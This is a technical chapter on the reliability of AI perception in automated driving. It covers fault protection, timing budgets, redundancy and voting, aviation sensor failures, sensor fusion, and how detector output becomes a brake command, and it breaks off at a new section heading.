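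Running the model twice and comparing the outputs can catch errors in the arithmetic, but it doubles the computing time or the hardware. If the outputs differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right, so the system needs a third run or has to discard the image. Two runs on the same permanently damaged circuit may also produce the same wrong answer. The two copies of the model must be identical. Rane's two builds of ResNet-50 disagreed on 3.44% of images, which would trigger about one alarm a second at 30 images per second.

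Chip designers can instead strengthen latches, the small storage cells between steps of a calculation. Li and colleagues report that using three copies of a latch takes 3.5 times the area and reduces its failure rate by a factor of a million. Errors are dangerous in only some bits, so the team could protect those bits most strongly. A mix of techniques reduced the latches' failure rate by a factor of 100 and increased their total area by about 20%.

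Range limits check whether the values inside a network are plausible. Engineers record the smallest and largest values in each layer on representative inputs, add a 10% margin and treat anything outside these limits as an error. In one team's tests, this caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer. A later version, Ranger, pulls excessive values back into the range instead of raising an alarm. It made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient to flipped bits without reducing their accuracy, and it added negligible computing time.

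These results come from the method's designers. Range limits usually miss a fault that replaces a value with zero, because zero tends to be within the normal range. They are also less useful for numbers stored as 8-bit integers, because quantisation has already fitted the integers to each layer's normal range, so a flipped bit cannot take a value outside it.

### A delay budget for braking

A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the car has hit the pedestrian. A delay budget divides the permitted time among the stages of the path. The figures below are made up for a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h):

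| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure and readout | 25 ms | 0.75 m |
| Pre-processing | 15 ms | 0.45 m |
| Inference | 30 ms | 0.9 m |
| Tracking and decision to brake | 40 ms | 1.2 m |
| Message to the brakes | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| Build-up of brake force | 80 ms | 2.4 m |
| Total | 200 ms | 6 m |

Waiting for further images to confirm a detection would add to this total, and so would losing an image. At 30 images per second, the car travels another metre before the next image arrives.

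The car needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. If it starts braking even one metre too late, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 1), or about 3.5 metres per second (12 km/h), and if it starts six metres too late, at 8.5 metres per second (31 km/h).

The time budget has to hold in the worst case. Suppose inference normally takes 30 milliseconds, but one run in 1,000 takes 130. The average rises only to 30.1 milliseconds, but at 30 images per second a slow run occurs 108 times an hour, and each time the car travels three metres farther before it can react.

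Such delays can arise when several programs compete for the same GPU or memory, or when a chip slows down to avoid overheating. They can also come at dangerous moments, because a crowded street gives the software more candidate objects to sort and track. Engineers therefore have to measure the running time on the product's own computer, with every other program running and in the most demanding scenes. Even then, the longest time they measure may not be the longest possible.

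A larger network may be more accurate but slower, so a team may have to trade accuracy against speed. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that combines a small, fast but inaccurate network on board with a large, accurate one in a data centre, whose results arrive late. When the networks were suitably sized, the vehicle strayed less from its planned course using both than using either alone.

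They also divided one GPU among several networks, each of which estimated a different quantity, such as the vehicle's sideways position or its heading. For each network size, they assumed a maximum error and calculated every state the vehicle could reach with errors up to that maximum. They looked for the division that kept all of these states within safe limits and used as little of the GPU as possible. In a simulator for small racing cars, giving the largest networks to the quantities that mattered most for safety led to better driving than a poor division of a larger share of the GPU. The guarantee holds only if the errors stay within the assumed maximums, which are hard to establish for a trained network on unfamiliar input.

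### Stale results and watchdog timers

A late answer can be worse than none if the next program treats it as current. Suppose images arrive every 33.3 milliseconds, the model takes 40 milliseconds to process each one, and the software queues the waiting images. Each image then waits 6.7 milliseconds longer than the one before. After three seconds, the answers are half a second late, although no single run took longer than 40 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that half second. A safer design discards old images and always processes the newest.

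Each answer should also carry the time when the camera took the image, so that later programs can reject an answer that is too old. A time stamp from the end of inference would make an old image look recent. The way these programs handle old answers needs testing too. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes an error in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software correctly detected that its latest perception data were out of date, but then deleted the data from a different source and kept the outdated data.

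If the program stops altogether, a watchdog timer can detect it. This is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that the program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program doesn't reset it in time, the watchdog restarts the computer or switches the system to a safe state. With the interval set to 100 milliseconds, the car can travel up to three metres before any response begins, and a restart takes much longer. Setting the interval too short triggers needless restarts.

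The program should also wait to reset the watchdog timer until the model has produced a complete answer for a new image. If a background task resets it instead, the watchdog won't trigger when inference hangs, and the brakes will keep receiving the last answer. Even with the correct reset, the watchdog checks only that an answer has arrived, so it won't catch a wrong answer that arrives on time.

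Engineers can test these mechanisms by connecting the product's real computer to a simulated road. *FaultGene* (2026) uses such a set-up to delay sensor data and flip bits in the processors while the simulated car responds to the results. If data arrive too late for the perception model to use, the test counts the image as lost.

### Bugs in driving software

Much of the software that moves, times and interprets a model's output is ordinary code, and studies of open-source driving systems found most of their recorded bugs outside perception. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Planning software had 135 (27%), and perception had 83 (17%), including 55 in object detection. Planning also accounted for 90 of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving. Even if every bug in perception and in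 the prediction of other road users' movements were in a trained model, 82% would be elsewhere.

Newer data show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues examined 1,331 repairs in the same two systems up to November 2023. Improvements to path planning made up 22.9% of the repair types they recorded, corrections to data flow between parts of the program 13.6%, and the integration of modules 6.5%. For openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 235 bugs. Bugs in the interface with different car models made up 31% and bugs in planning and control 26%. Tang and colleagues put bugs in the AI model itself in a separate class.

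The models may cause more of the risk than these shares suggest. A bug count records what developers repaired in the code. If a network misses pedestrians at dusk, developers may fix it with new training data, and the weakness may never be recorded as a bug. A misspelt instruction in a manual also counts as much as a wrong braking command. In Garcia and colleagues' sample, 49 bugs concerned documentation, and another 81 prevented the software from building or installing properly, problems that would normally show up long before the car moved.

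A bug's risk depends on how often it takes effect on the road and how much harm it then does, but the records rarely contain either. Only five of the 499 reports explicitly described a safety or security problem. Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical too, but reports of software crashes seldom stated what would have happened to the vehicle. The number of recorded bugs also depends on where developers looked. Apollo had more recorded driving bugs than Autoware, possibly because its developers searched harder for them.

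The counts show that faults that change a vehicle's course or speed are common in code that accuracy tests do not run. Testing each program separately would also miss some of them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, where failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file. Chen and colleagues included only repairs to a single file, so their figures probably understate the share of bugs that required changes in several places.

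## Redundant sensors: voting, fusion and common-cause failure

If a dirty lens, a flipped bit or a bug corrupts one channel, a second channel with its own sensor and software can still supply the right answer. The second channel only helps if it is right when the first is wrong, which designers often assume without measuring.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means that a system has more channels than it needs to do its job. Diversity means that the channels differ in design, for example because one uses a camera and the other radar, or because different teams wrote their software. Independence is a statistical property. Two channels fail independently if the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely, so that

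P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Designers can make sensor channels redundant and diverse, but this does not guarantee that the channels will fail independently in service. Low sun can blind two identical cameras mounted side by side, which are redundant but not diverse. A camera and a radar are diverse, but one blown fuse disables both if they share a power supply.

Channels can also be independent for one cause of failure but not for another. For example, random memory faults in two identical computers can be independent, but an error in their common software can affect both.

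### Three voting rules

Suppose each channel reports whether there is a person in the lane, missing a person with probability *m* and raising a false alarm with probability *f*. With one-out-of-two voting, the car brakes if either channel reports a person. With two-out-of-two voting, it brakes only if both do, and with two-out-of-three voting, it brakes if at least two of the three do.

The last two columns show the probabilities for independent channels that each miss 1% of people and raise a false alarm in 0.1% of empty scenes.

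| Rule | Probability of a miss | Probability of a false alarm | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *m* | *f* | 1% | 0.1% |
| One-out-of-two | *m*² | 2*f* − *f*² | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two-out-of-two | 2*m* − *m*² | *f*² | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| Two-out-of-three | 3*m*² − 2*m*³ | 3*f*² − 2*f*³ | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

If the system acts when either channel detects a hazard, misses become a hundred times rarer but false alarms double. If it acts only when both channels detect one, false alarms become a thousand times rarer but misses nearly double. The same two sensors may therefore need one rule for emergency braking and another for a function that is dangerous when it acts unnecessarily.

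A third channel reduces both errors. Two-out-of-three voting misses a person if both channels in any of the three possible pairs miss them, hence the 3*m*². But every result passes through a single voter, the hardware or software that applies the rule. If the voter fails with probability *v*, the system misses a person with probability of about *v* + 3*m*². A voter that fails one time in a thousand would raise the miss rate in this example from 0.03% to about 0.13%.

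### When two channels miss the same person

All of these figures assume independence. If two channels each miss a person with probability *m* and their misses have a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is:

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, this gives a joint miss rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if misses were independent.

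The relative error grows as the channels improve. If each channel misses only 0.1% of people and the correlation is still 0.1, joint misses are about 101 times as frequent as under independence. The tenfold reduction in each channel's miss rate therefore reduces joint misses only about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold under independence.

A small correlation is also hard to detect in a test. If two channels each miss 1% of people, then in 10,000 scenes with a person, both would miss the same person about once if their misses were independent, and about 11 times if the correlation were 0.1. If each channel missed 0.1%, a tester would need a million scenes to expect one joint miss under independence. Testing each channel separately gives no information about the correlation.

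Misses are correlated between channels viewing the same scene. They are also correlated between successive images from one channel, as they were in the taxiing aircraft's sign detector. Two cameras taking twelve images each therefore do not provide 24 independent chances to find a sign.

### The common-cause calculation

Safety engineers usually treat shared failures with the beta-factor model. It splits each channel's failure probability *p* into a share β that hits all channels at once and a remainder that hits each channel independently. For two-out-of-three voting, the probability that the system fails is approximately:

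P(system fails) ≈ β × *p* + 3 × [(1 − β) × *p*]²

If three channels each fail with probability 10⁻³ and all failures are independent, β is zero and the system fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the total is about 10⁻⁴, which is 34 times the probability with independent failures.

Even a β of 0.3% would double the independent result. Adding channels of the same kind doesn't help either, because it leaves the first term unchanged. With a β of 10%, ten channels would still fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴.

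The model's weakness is that β is hard to estimate, because common-cause failures are rare and engineers seldom have enough data to calculate their share. IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation, differences in technology and maintenance procedures. The checklist makes estimates consistent between projects, but they remain largely judgements. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, although in a three-channel system, two wrong channels are enough to defeat the vote.

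### Two frozen sensors off Perpignan

Investigators could reconstruct what each sensor measured in two similar cases, an accident and a serious incident, involving aircraft without AI. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to Air New Zealand crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight. All seven people on board died, according to *Information Sheet I*, a synopsis by the French accident investigation agency, BEA.

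The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors like those described for the A330, each with a vane that turns with the airflow. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and water entered at least two of them. The A320 heats the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, so the water froze in cruise.

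Angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving within about two minutes of each other and stayed at 4.2° and 3.8°, according to BEA report passages reproduced in a case study by James Albright. Both angles were normal for cruise and almost the same, so the monitoring software gave no warning. Raab and Fezans, in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, describe this as a general weakness of comparing sensors, because a stuck sensor's reading still matches those of working sensors in steady cruise.

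About 40 minutes later, the crew tested the protection that should stop the aircraft from stalling. They let the aircraft slow down at about 3,000 feet and waited for the computers to intervene. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen values didn't, and the protection never triggered. At 99 knots, sensor 3 set off the stall warning, so it was still working.

The BEA's findings on the accident indicate that the blockage of sensors 1 and 2 disabled the protection and that the monitoring did not detect the blockage. They do not list a rejection of sensor 3 as the cause, although *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), an engineer's post on the blog satcom.guru, presents the accident as two failed sensors outvoting a good one. In the closely related A321, the computers use the angles from sensors 1 and 2 unless they have rejected either sensor. If the A320 followed the same rule, sensor 3's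 correct reading could have had no effect on the protection even without being outvoted.

The BEA, quoted in *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, attributed the crash to an improvised demonstration of a protection that could not trigger. The frozen sensors alone would not have caused it. If the crew had taken account of the minimum speeds in their check programme, they would have known to stop before the stall. They also performed the test at a low height, whereas Airbus's manual for trained test crews specifies 14,000 feet.

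During the slowdown, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust, which pitched the nose up further. Nobody used the manual trim wheel or reduced thrust for long enough to regain control. The BEA also cited heavy workload and the lack of rules for such flights, and said poor coordination and fatigue were probably factors.

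Comparing the sensors caused a further problem after the stall. The aircraft's violent movements made the airspeed readings diverge, and the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to its most basic mode, which has no automatic trim. The crew did not react to a displayed instruction to trim by hand.

The fault had shown up before the test, when the aircraft compared two estimates of its weight, one based on the angle of attack and the other on the take-off weight and the fuel used. The estimates differed, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The fuel calculation didn't use the vanes, so freezing could not affect it as it could have affected a third identical vane.

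### How the A321 rejected its working sensor

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in rain. According to Germany's accident investigators (BFU, 2015), angle-of-attack sensor 1 froze eight minutes after take-off and sensor 2 froze a minute later, both at about 4.5°, a plausible angle for the climb.

The angle at which the stall protection intervenes falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. As the aircraft accelerated, this limit fell to 4.2°, 0.3° below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection activated and pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute until the captain pulled his sidestick fully back.

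The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the nose-down command began. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* notes that this sensor was not frozen.

The rule makes this outcome almost inevitable. The computers calculate the mean of all three angles and reject a sensor that is too far from it. Suppose two sensors are frozen at 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°. The mean is 3.5°, so each frozen sensor is 1° away from it and the working one is 2° away. When two sensors match and the third differs, the third is always twice as far from the mean as either of the others, so it reaches the rejection limit first.

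The rejection misdirected the search for the fault, but it did not start the descent, because the protection was already using only sensors 1 and 2. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3, and on a technician's advice the crew switched off the corresponding air data unit, which had no effect. The captain had to pull the sidestick back continuously to hold altitude until the crew also switched off unit 2, 55 minutes after the upset began. With two of the three units off, the flight control system switched to a mode without this protection, and normal handling returned.

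The manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage. The sensors had the same part number and were exposed to the same rain and cold. Two failures a minute apart are hard to explain as independent events, even if the mechanism is unknown.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2012) had already reported that all three sensors on an A330 jammed during a climb. Investigators suspected the conic plates on which the sensors were mounted. The A320 family used similar plates, which a previous EASA directive had made mandatory. A part that operators fit to every sensor to improve safety can thus become a common cause of failure, and when all three sensors jam, no voting rule can select a correct value.

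After the A321 incident, regulators required operators to replace certain sensors. The American rule, as summarised by the US Department of Transportation, also requires inspections and heating tests of other sensors. European regulators had found some older designs more vulnerable to harsh conditions than the newest one. Fitting the best design in all three positions lowers the failure probability *p* in the beta-factor formula, but the three sensors are still identical, so β may remain high.

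### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS could push the nose down based on readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings from one sensor activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The crews' actions also affected the outcome. According to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, the BEA criticised the limited coordination between the Ethiopian pilots. The pilots also failed to reduce thrust, which let the aircraft accelerate until the controls became extremely hard to move.

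MCAS used no voting, so its failure was simpler than those on the Airbus aircraft. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the disagreement. The system didn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because the aircraft can fly with MCAS switched off. Boeing proposed this change. Two channels are enough for a function that can safely stop, but a function that must continue needs a way to identify the correct value.

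A function must also respond when a comparison shows that its sensors disagree. On the older 737-800, the displays show a disagreement message, with no sound, when the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds, as Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* explains. A warning like this informs pilots but does not prevent software from using the wrong angle.

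### A different measurement instead of a third copy

The satcom.guru post argues against simply adding a third vane to the 737, because without better fault detection a third vane could make the system more complex and less available. The author, a former Boeing avionics supervisor, prefers tests that find a failed sensor without comparing it with another vane. The captain's sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had a large constant error that such a test could have found during the take-off run.

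Raab and Fezans, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), examined three ways to check the angle of attack against other measurements. The simplest uses the inertial reference system, which measures the aircraft's motion from inside the fuselage, away from ice and rain. From the aircraft's forward speed *u* and vertical speed *w*, both relative to its own axes, it gives an inertial angle:

α_inertial = arctan(*w* / *u*)

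The check subtracts the inertial estimate of angle of attack from the vane's reading and treats a large difference as a fault. But the vane measures motion relative to the air, while the inertial system measures motion relative to the ground. At an airspeed of 200 metres per second, a vertical gust of 10 metres per second changes the true angle of attack by about 2.9° but does not immediately change the inertial estimate. With a tight limit, the check would therefore reject a working vane in turbulence.

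A second method calculates the angle from a model of the wing's lift, which the researchers fitted to more than 360 flight manoeuvres. It accounts for wind better, but it needs air pressure measurements from the same air data system, so a single cause could corrupt both the vane and the check. The third method checks the angle's rate of change against the aircraft's measured rotation and acceleration.

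Raab and Fezans tested the methods on flights with working vanes, including aggressive manoeuvres, because a check that gives false alarms there would be of little use. In one manoeuvre, the vane's position about ten metres from the accelerometers changed its local angle by about 1°, which the software had to correct for before comparing the values. Diversity makes a shared failure less likely, but it also increases the ordinary differences between channels, which limits how small a fault a comparison can detect.

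### Do separately written programs fail independently?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test for software. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

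Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 19. The published counts work out to about 700 failures per million for an average program and about 37 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. In the beta-factor model, the programs shared about 5% of their failures.

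The programmers were students and the task was small, so the 5% figure may not hold for other software. But the experiment shows that using separate teams does not guarantee independent failures. If some inputs are harder than others for every team, failures will coincide even when no two programs contain the same error.

### Do different neural networks fail independently?

Trained models share a specification, and their developers often also use the same public datasets, similar architectures and the same pretrained networks. If a person is hard to see in an image, every network that receives that image will have difficulty detecting them.

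Researchers have proposed voting among models. *N-Version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) distinguishes model diversity, where different models process the same input, from input diversity, where the models receive different data about the same scene. The distinction matters when choosing channels because a second network on the same camera can correct a weakness of the first but can't find a pedestrian hidden by a smear on the lens.

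To measure whether two models make mistakes on the same inputs, researchers can use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two networks with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. For two models with equal accuracy, κ equals the correlation ρ in the formula for joint misses. These two networks would therefore both be wrong on 5.5% of images, instead of the 1% expected by chance.

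In *Beyond Accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this measure to image classifiers and people. They found that convolutional networks with different architectures made strikingly similar errors. Replacing one standard network with another may therefore add less diversity than expected.

Changing the training method has more effect. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022) compared many image models in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* and found that the more the training methods differed, the less correlated the models' errors were. Combining two models, each about 76.5% accurate, raised accuracy to 83.4%. That is a large gain for a classifier, but it removed less than a third of the errors.

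More accurate models don't necessarily fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't transfer to pedestrian detectors, which do a very different task, but it shows how a majority vote among separately built models can confirm a wrong answer.

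### Do different sensors fail independently?

Sensors that work on different physical principles have a better chance. Radar needs no daylight, and lidar measures distance directly. But each pairing still has shared causes of failure:

| Cause | Two identical cameras | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Affects both | Mainly affects the camera | Affects the camera |
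| Dense fog | Affects both | Affects both | Mainly affects the camera |
| Bent common bracket | Affects both | Affects both | Affects both |
| Wrong common clock | Affects both | Affects both | Affects both |
| Person hidden behind a parked van | Affects both | Affects both | Usually affects both |

An attacker can also create a common cause of failure. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) shaped solid objects, such as traffic cones, so that both camera and lidar detectors would miss them. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against fusion software in driving systems. Such objects are rare on real roads, but they show that one attack can deceive both kinds of sensor.

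To estimate how often ordinary failures coincide, engineers need to know what was on the road, and labelling that by hand is expensive. *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) proposed a statistical method that instead infers each sensor's reliability from the data of several redundant sensors. If a camera and a lidar repeatedly report a cyclist and the radar doesn't, the radar is probably missing cyclists. A manufacturer could then estimate sensor reliability from a whole fleet's data without labelling every drive.

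Shared misses limit this approach. If all three sensors miss the same cyclist, their data agree and look like data from an empty road. Agreement alone can't show whether the sensors are reliable or fail together, so the result depends on the statistical model's assumptions about the dependence between errors. Fleet data can reduce the amount of labelling, but engineers still need some scenes where they know from another source what was present.

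### Why fusion is not voting

A voting rule keeps the channels separate until each has produced an answer. Sensor fusion merges their data into one estimate, which can be more accurate than any single sensor's but can also include one sensor's error.

Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres, with a standard error of 4 metres, and a radar puts it at 60 metres, with a standard error of 2 metres. A common fusion method weights each distance *x* by the inverse of its squared standard error σ:

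*x*_fused = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The fused estimate is 56 metres, with a standard error of 1.8 metres. If the radar has picked up a different car farther ahead, this estimate is 16 metres too long, yet its stated error is smaller than that of either measurement. The formula is correct only if both sensors measure the same object and their errors are independent.

A vote on three distance measurements could take the median. For measurements of 40, 41 and 60 metres, the median is 41 and the average is 47. The median would still be 41 if the third measurement were even larger. In normal operation, the median is somewhat less accurate than the average because it discards two of the measurements.

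The stage at which fusion happens also affects the number of channels. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the lists of detected objects. In early fusion, software merges the sensor data first, and one model processes the result. Many recent networks fall between the two and merge the features that their first layers extract from each sensor's data.

Late fusion lets engineers measure how often each detector misses a person and whether the misses coincide, but it loses weak evidence. A faint camera image and a few lidar points may each fall below the detection threshold, while one model that receives both could recognise the pedestrian. With early fusion, both sensors feed a single model, so they count as one channel for any failure of that model. A safety calculation must not multiply the failure probabilities of the camera and the lidar for such failures.

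### Learned fusion and a missing sensor

Engineers don't specify how much each sensor counts in a trained fusion network. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, so if the lidar data make most objects easy to find, few errors remain from which the network could learn to use the camera. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) found that networks tend to rely on one kind of input and underuse the other. Accuracy with both sensors can still be excellent, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the dependence.

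The fusion architecture can also create a single point of failure. Liang, Xie and colleagues pointed out in *BEVFusion* (2022) that many camera-lidar detectors used the lidar points to decide which parts of the images to examine. Without lidar, these detectors could not detect anything, even with perfect images. The camera improved their accuracy but could not serve as a backup for the lidar.

Designers can reduce this dependence. For *MetaBEV* (2023), Ge, Chen and colleagues built a network that can work with either sensor missing. Without lidar, it scored 35.5 percentage points higher on detection than an earlier fusion network, so the earlier network had not used camera information worth at least that many points. Without cameras, MetaBEV still scored 69.2%. Lidar therefore remained the more important sensor for this task, which involves locating objects in three dimensions.

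Removing a sensor is an easier test than feeding the network wrong data, because the software can detect that data are missing. A lidar that sends a plausible but outdated scan, or a camera with fog on the lens, still delivers input, and the network has to give it less weight without a fault signal. A manufacturer that counts a fused sensor as a backup needs test results with each sensor switched off and with each sensor delivering wrong data.

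### Crashes with one sensor right

Fusion can fail even when both sensors work and one of them is correct. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for such failures in openpilot, which combines a camera and a radar to follow the vehicle ahead. They ran openpilot in the CARLA simulator and used an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying the most dangerous scenarios, to find crashes where the fused estimate was wrong although at least one sensor's output was close to the truth.

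A crash involving a bad fused estimate might have happened anyway, for example because another car cut in too late for braking to help. The team therefore replayed the scenarios with different fusion logic and attributed a crash to fusion only if the change prevented it. They found more than 150 fusion errors this way across two fusion methods and two driving environments.

The search was designed to find crashes, so this number doesn't measure how often they occur on the road. It does show that the sensors can provide enough information to avoid a crash that the combined system then causes. Zhong and colleagues say this happens because the fusion software doesn't identify which sensor is more accurate at a given moment.

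A designer could avoid some of these crashes with one-out-of-two voting, which brakes whenever either sensor reports a close vehicle, but this brings back the extra false alarms. A compromise is to slow down gently while the sensors disagree and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger. The vehicle must then still be able to stop in time despite the delay in braking hard.

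## Post-processing: how model output becomes a command

For each image, a detector outputs a long list of candidate boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score. Ordinary software usually turns this list into a brake command in six steps, and engineers can change the settings of each step without retraining the model.

| Step | Typical setting | Effect of raising it | Who usually sets it |
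|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Lowest score that counts as a detection | More misses, fewer false alarms, later first detection | Developers of the detector |
| Duplicate removal | Overlap above which two boxes count as one object | Fewer misses of people close together, more duplicates, slightly more computing time | Developers of the detector, who often keep a default |
| Tracking | Time for which an undetected object stays on record | Fewer misses during gaps, more false alarms from objects that have gone, less delay when an object reappears | Perception engineers |
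| Prediction | How far ahead the software projects movement | Fewer misses, more false alarms, earlier reaction | Prediction and planning engineers |
| Confirmation | Number of detections needed before the system reacts | More misses, fewer false alarms, longer delay | Engineers of the braking function |
| Release rule | How hard the car would have to brake before the software acts | More late or missed braking, fewer false alarms, longer delay | Vehicle manufacturer |

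Lowering a setting has the opposite effect. Companies divide the work differently, and a supplier that sells a complete camera unit may set most of these values itself.

### Scores and duplicate boxes

The confidence threshold affects when the system first detects an object, as well as the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose a pedestrian's confidence score is 0.3 at 60 metres and rises by 0.1 for every ten metres the car approaches. The system detects her at 40 metres if the threshold is 0.5, but only at 30 metres if it is 0.6. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the higher threshold delays detection by half a second.

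A low threshold causes many false detections because the detector scores so many candidate boxes. With 8,000 boxes per image and 30 images per second, it scores 240,000 boxes a second. If one empty box in a million exceeds the threshold, a false detection appears about every four seconds.

One pedestrian usually produces several overlapping boxes. The standard method of removing the extra ones, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much. It then repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is:

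overlap = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

The boxes around two people walking side by side can overlap as much as two boxes around the same person. Suppose two boxes are equally tall and 60 pixels wide, and one lies 20 pixels to the side of the other. They share 40 pixels of width and together cover 80, so the overlap is 0.5. With a limit of 0.45, the software deletes one of the boxes and loses a person. With a limit of 0.6, it keeps both people, but it also keeps a duplicate box around a single person if that box is shifted by 20 pixels.

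If the software loses one of two people, it often does no harm, because the car brakes for the other. The loss matters if they separate, for example when an adult stops at the kerb and the child beside him walks on. The software may then start tracking the child only once she is in the road.

Some newer detectors don't need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a network trained to produce one box per object, partly because duplicate removal slows down real-time systems. But engineers then have no overlap limit to adjust, so if the network merges two people into one, they have to retrain it.

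### Tracking and its memory

A tracker links the detections in successive images into one history per object. For each object on record, it predicts the position in the next image, looks for a detection nearby and corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The factor *K* lies between 0 and 1. With a high value, the tracker follows real movements quickly but also copies the detector's errors. A low value smooths out the errors but makes the tracker react late when a pedestrian starts to run. The tracker calculates an object's speed and direction from its recorded positions, so it can't give a speed when it has only one.

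A tracker that processes 30 images a second and keeps undetected objects for 60 images can keep track of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van for up to two seconds. However, the car may also brake for someone who has already left the road.

Developers can also use a lower threshold for continuing a track than for starting one. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) first matches high-scoring boxes to known objects, then uses low-scoring ones to continue tracks that are still unmatched. A low-scoring box where a known pedestrian should be is much better evidence than the same box on an empty road. The change improved nine existing trackers by 1 to 10 points on a 100-point measure of how consistently they identify the same object over time. However, it does not help with a pedestrian whose boxes have never scored high.

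Tracking protects well against scattered misses, as in the simulated stop-sign tests. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that an attack that only disrupts detection has to succeed in over 98% of images to affect the tracker's result. They then designed an attack that needs to succeed in far fewer images. It shifts the detected box slightly, so the tracker still accepts it as the same object but calculates a false movement. The estimated position then drifts away from the real object. When the attack ends, the correct detections may no longer match the track, and the software then needs several more images to accept them as a new object.

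On recorded street scenes, this attack succeeded nearly every time and needed errors in three images on average, sometimes in only one. Attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time. Because an attacker chose these errors, the result doesn't show how often ordinary errors mislead a tracker. Testers should still measure errors in position as well as missed detections, because a few consistent shifts can do more damage than many misses.

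An attacker can also exploit the time these steps take. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes altered images that slow down detection and tracking. In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the delays led to crashes in around 95% of runs on average.

### From a track to a brake command

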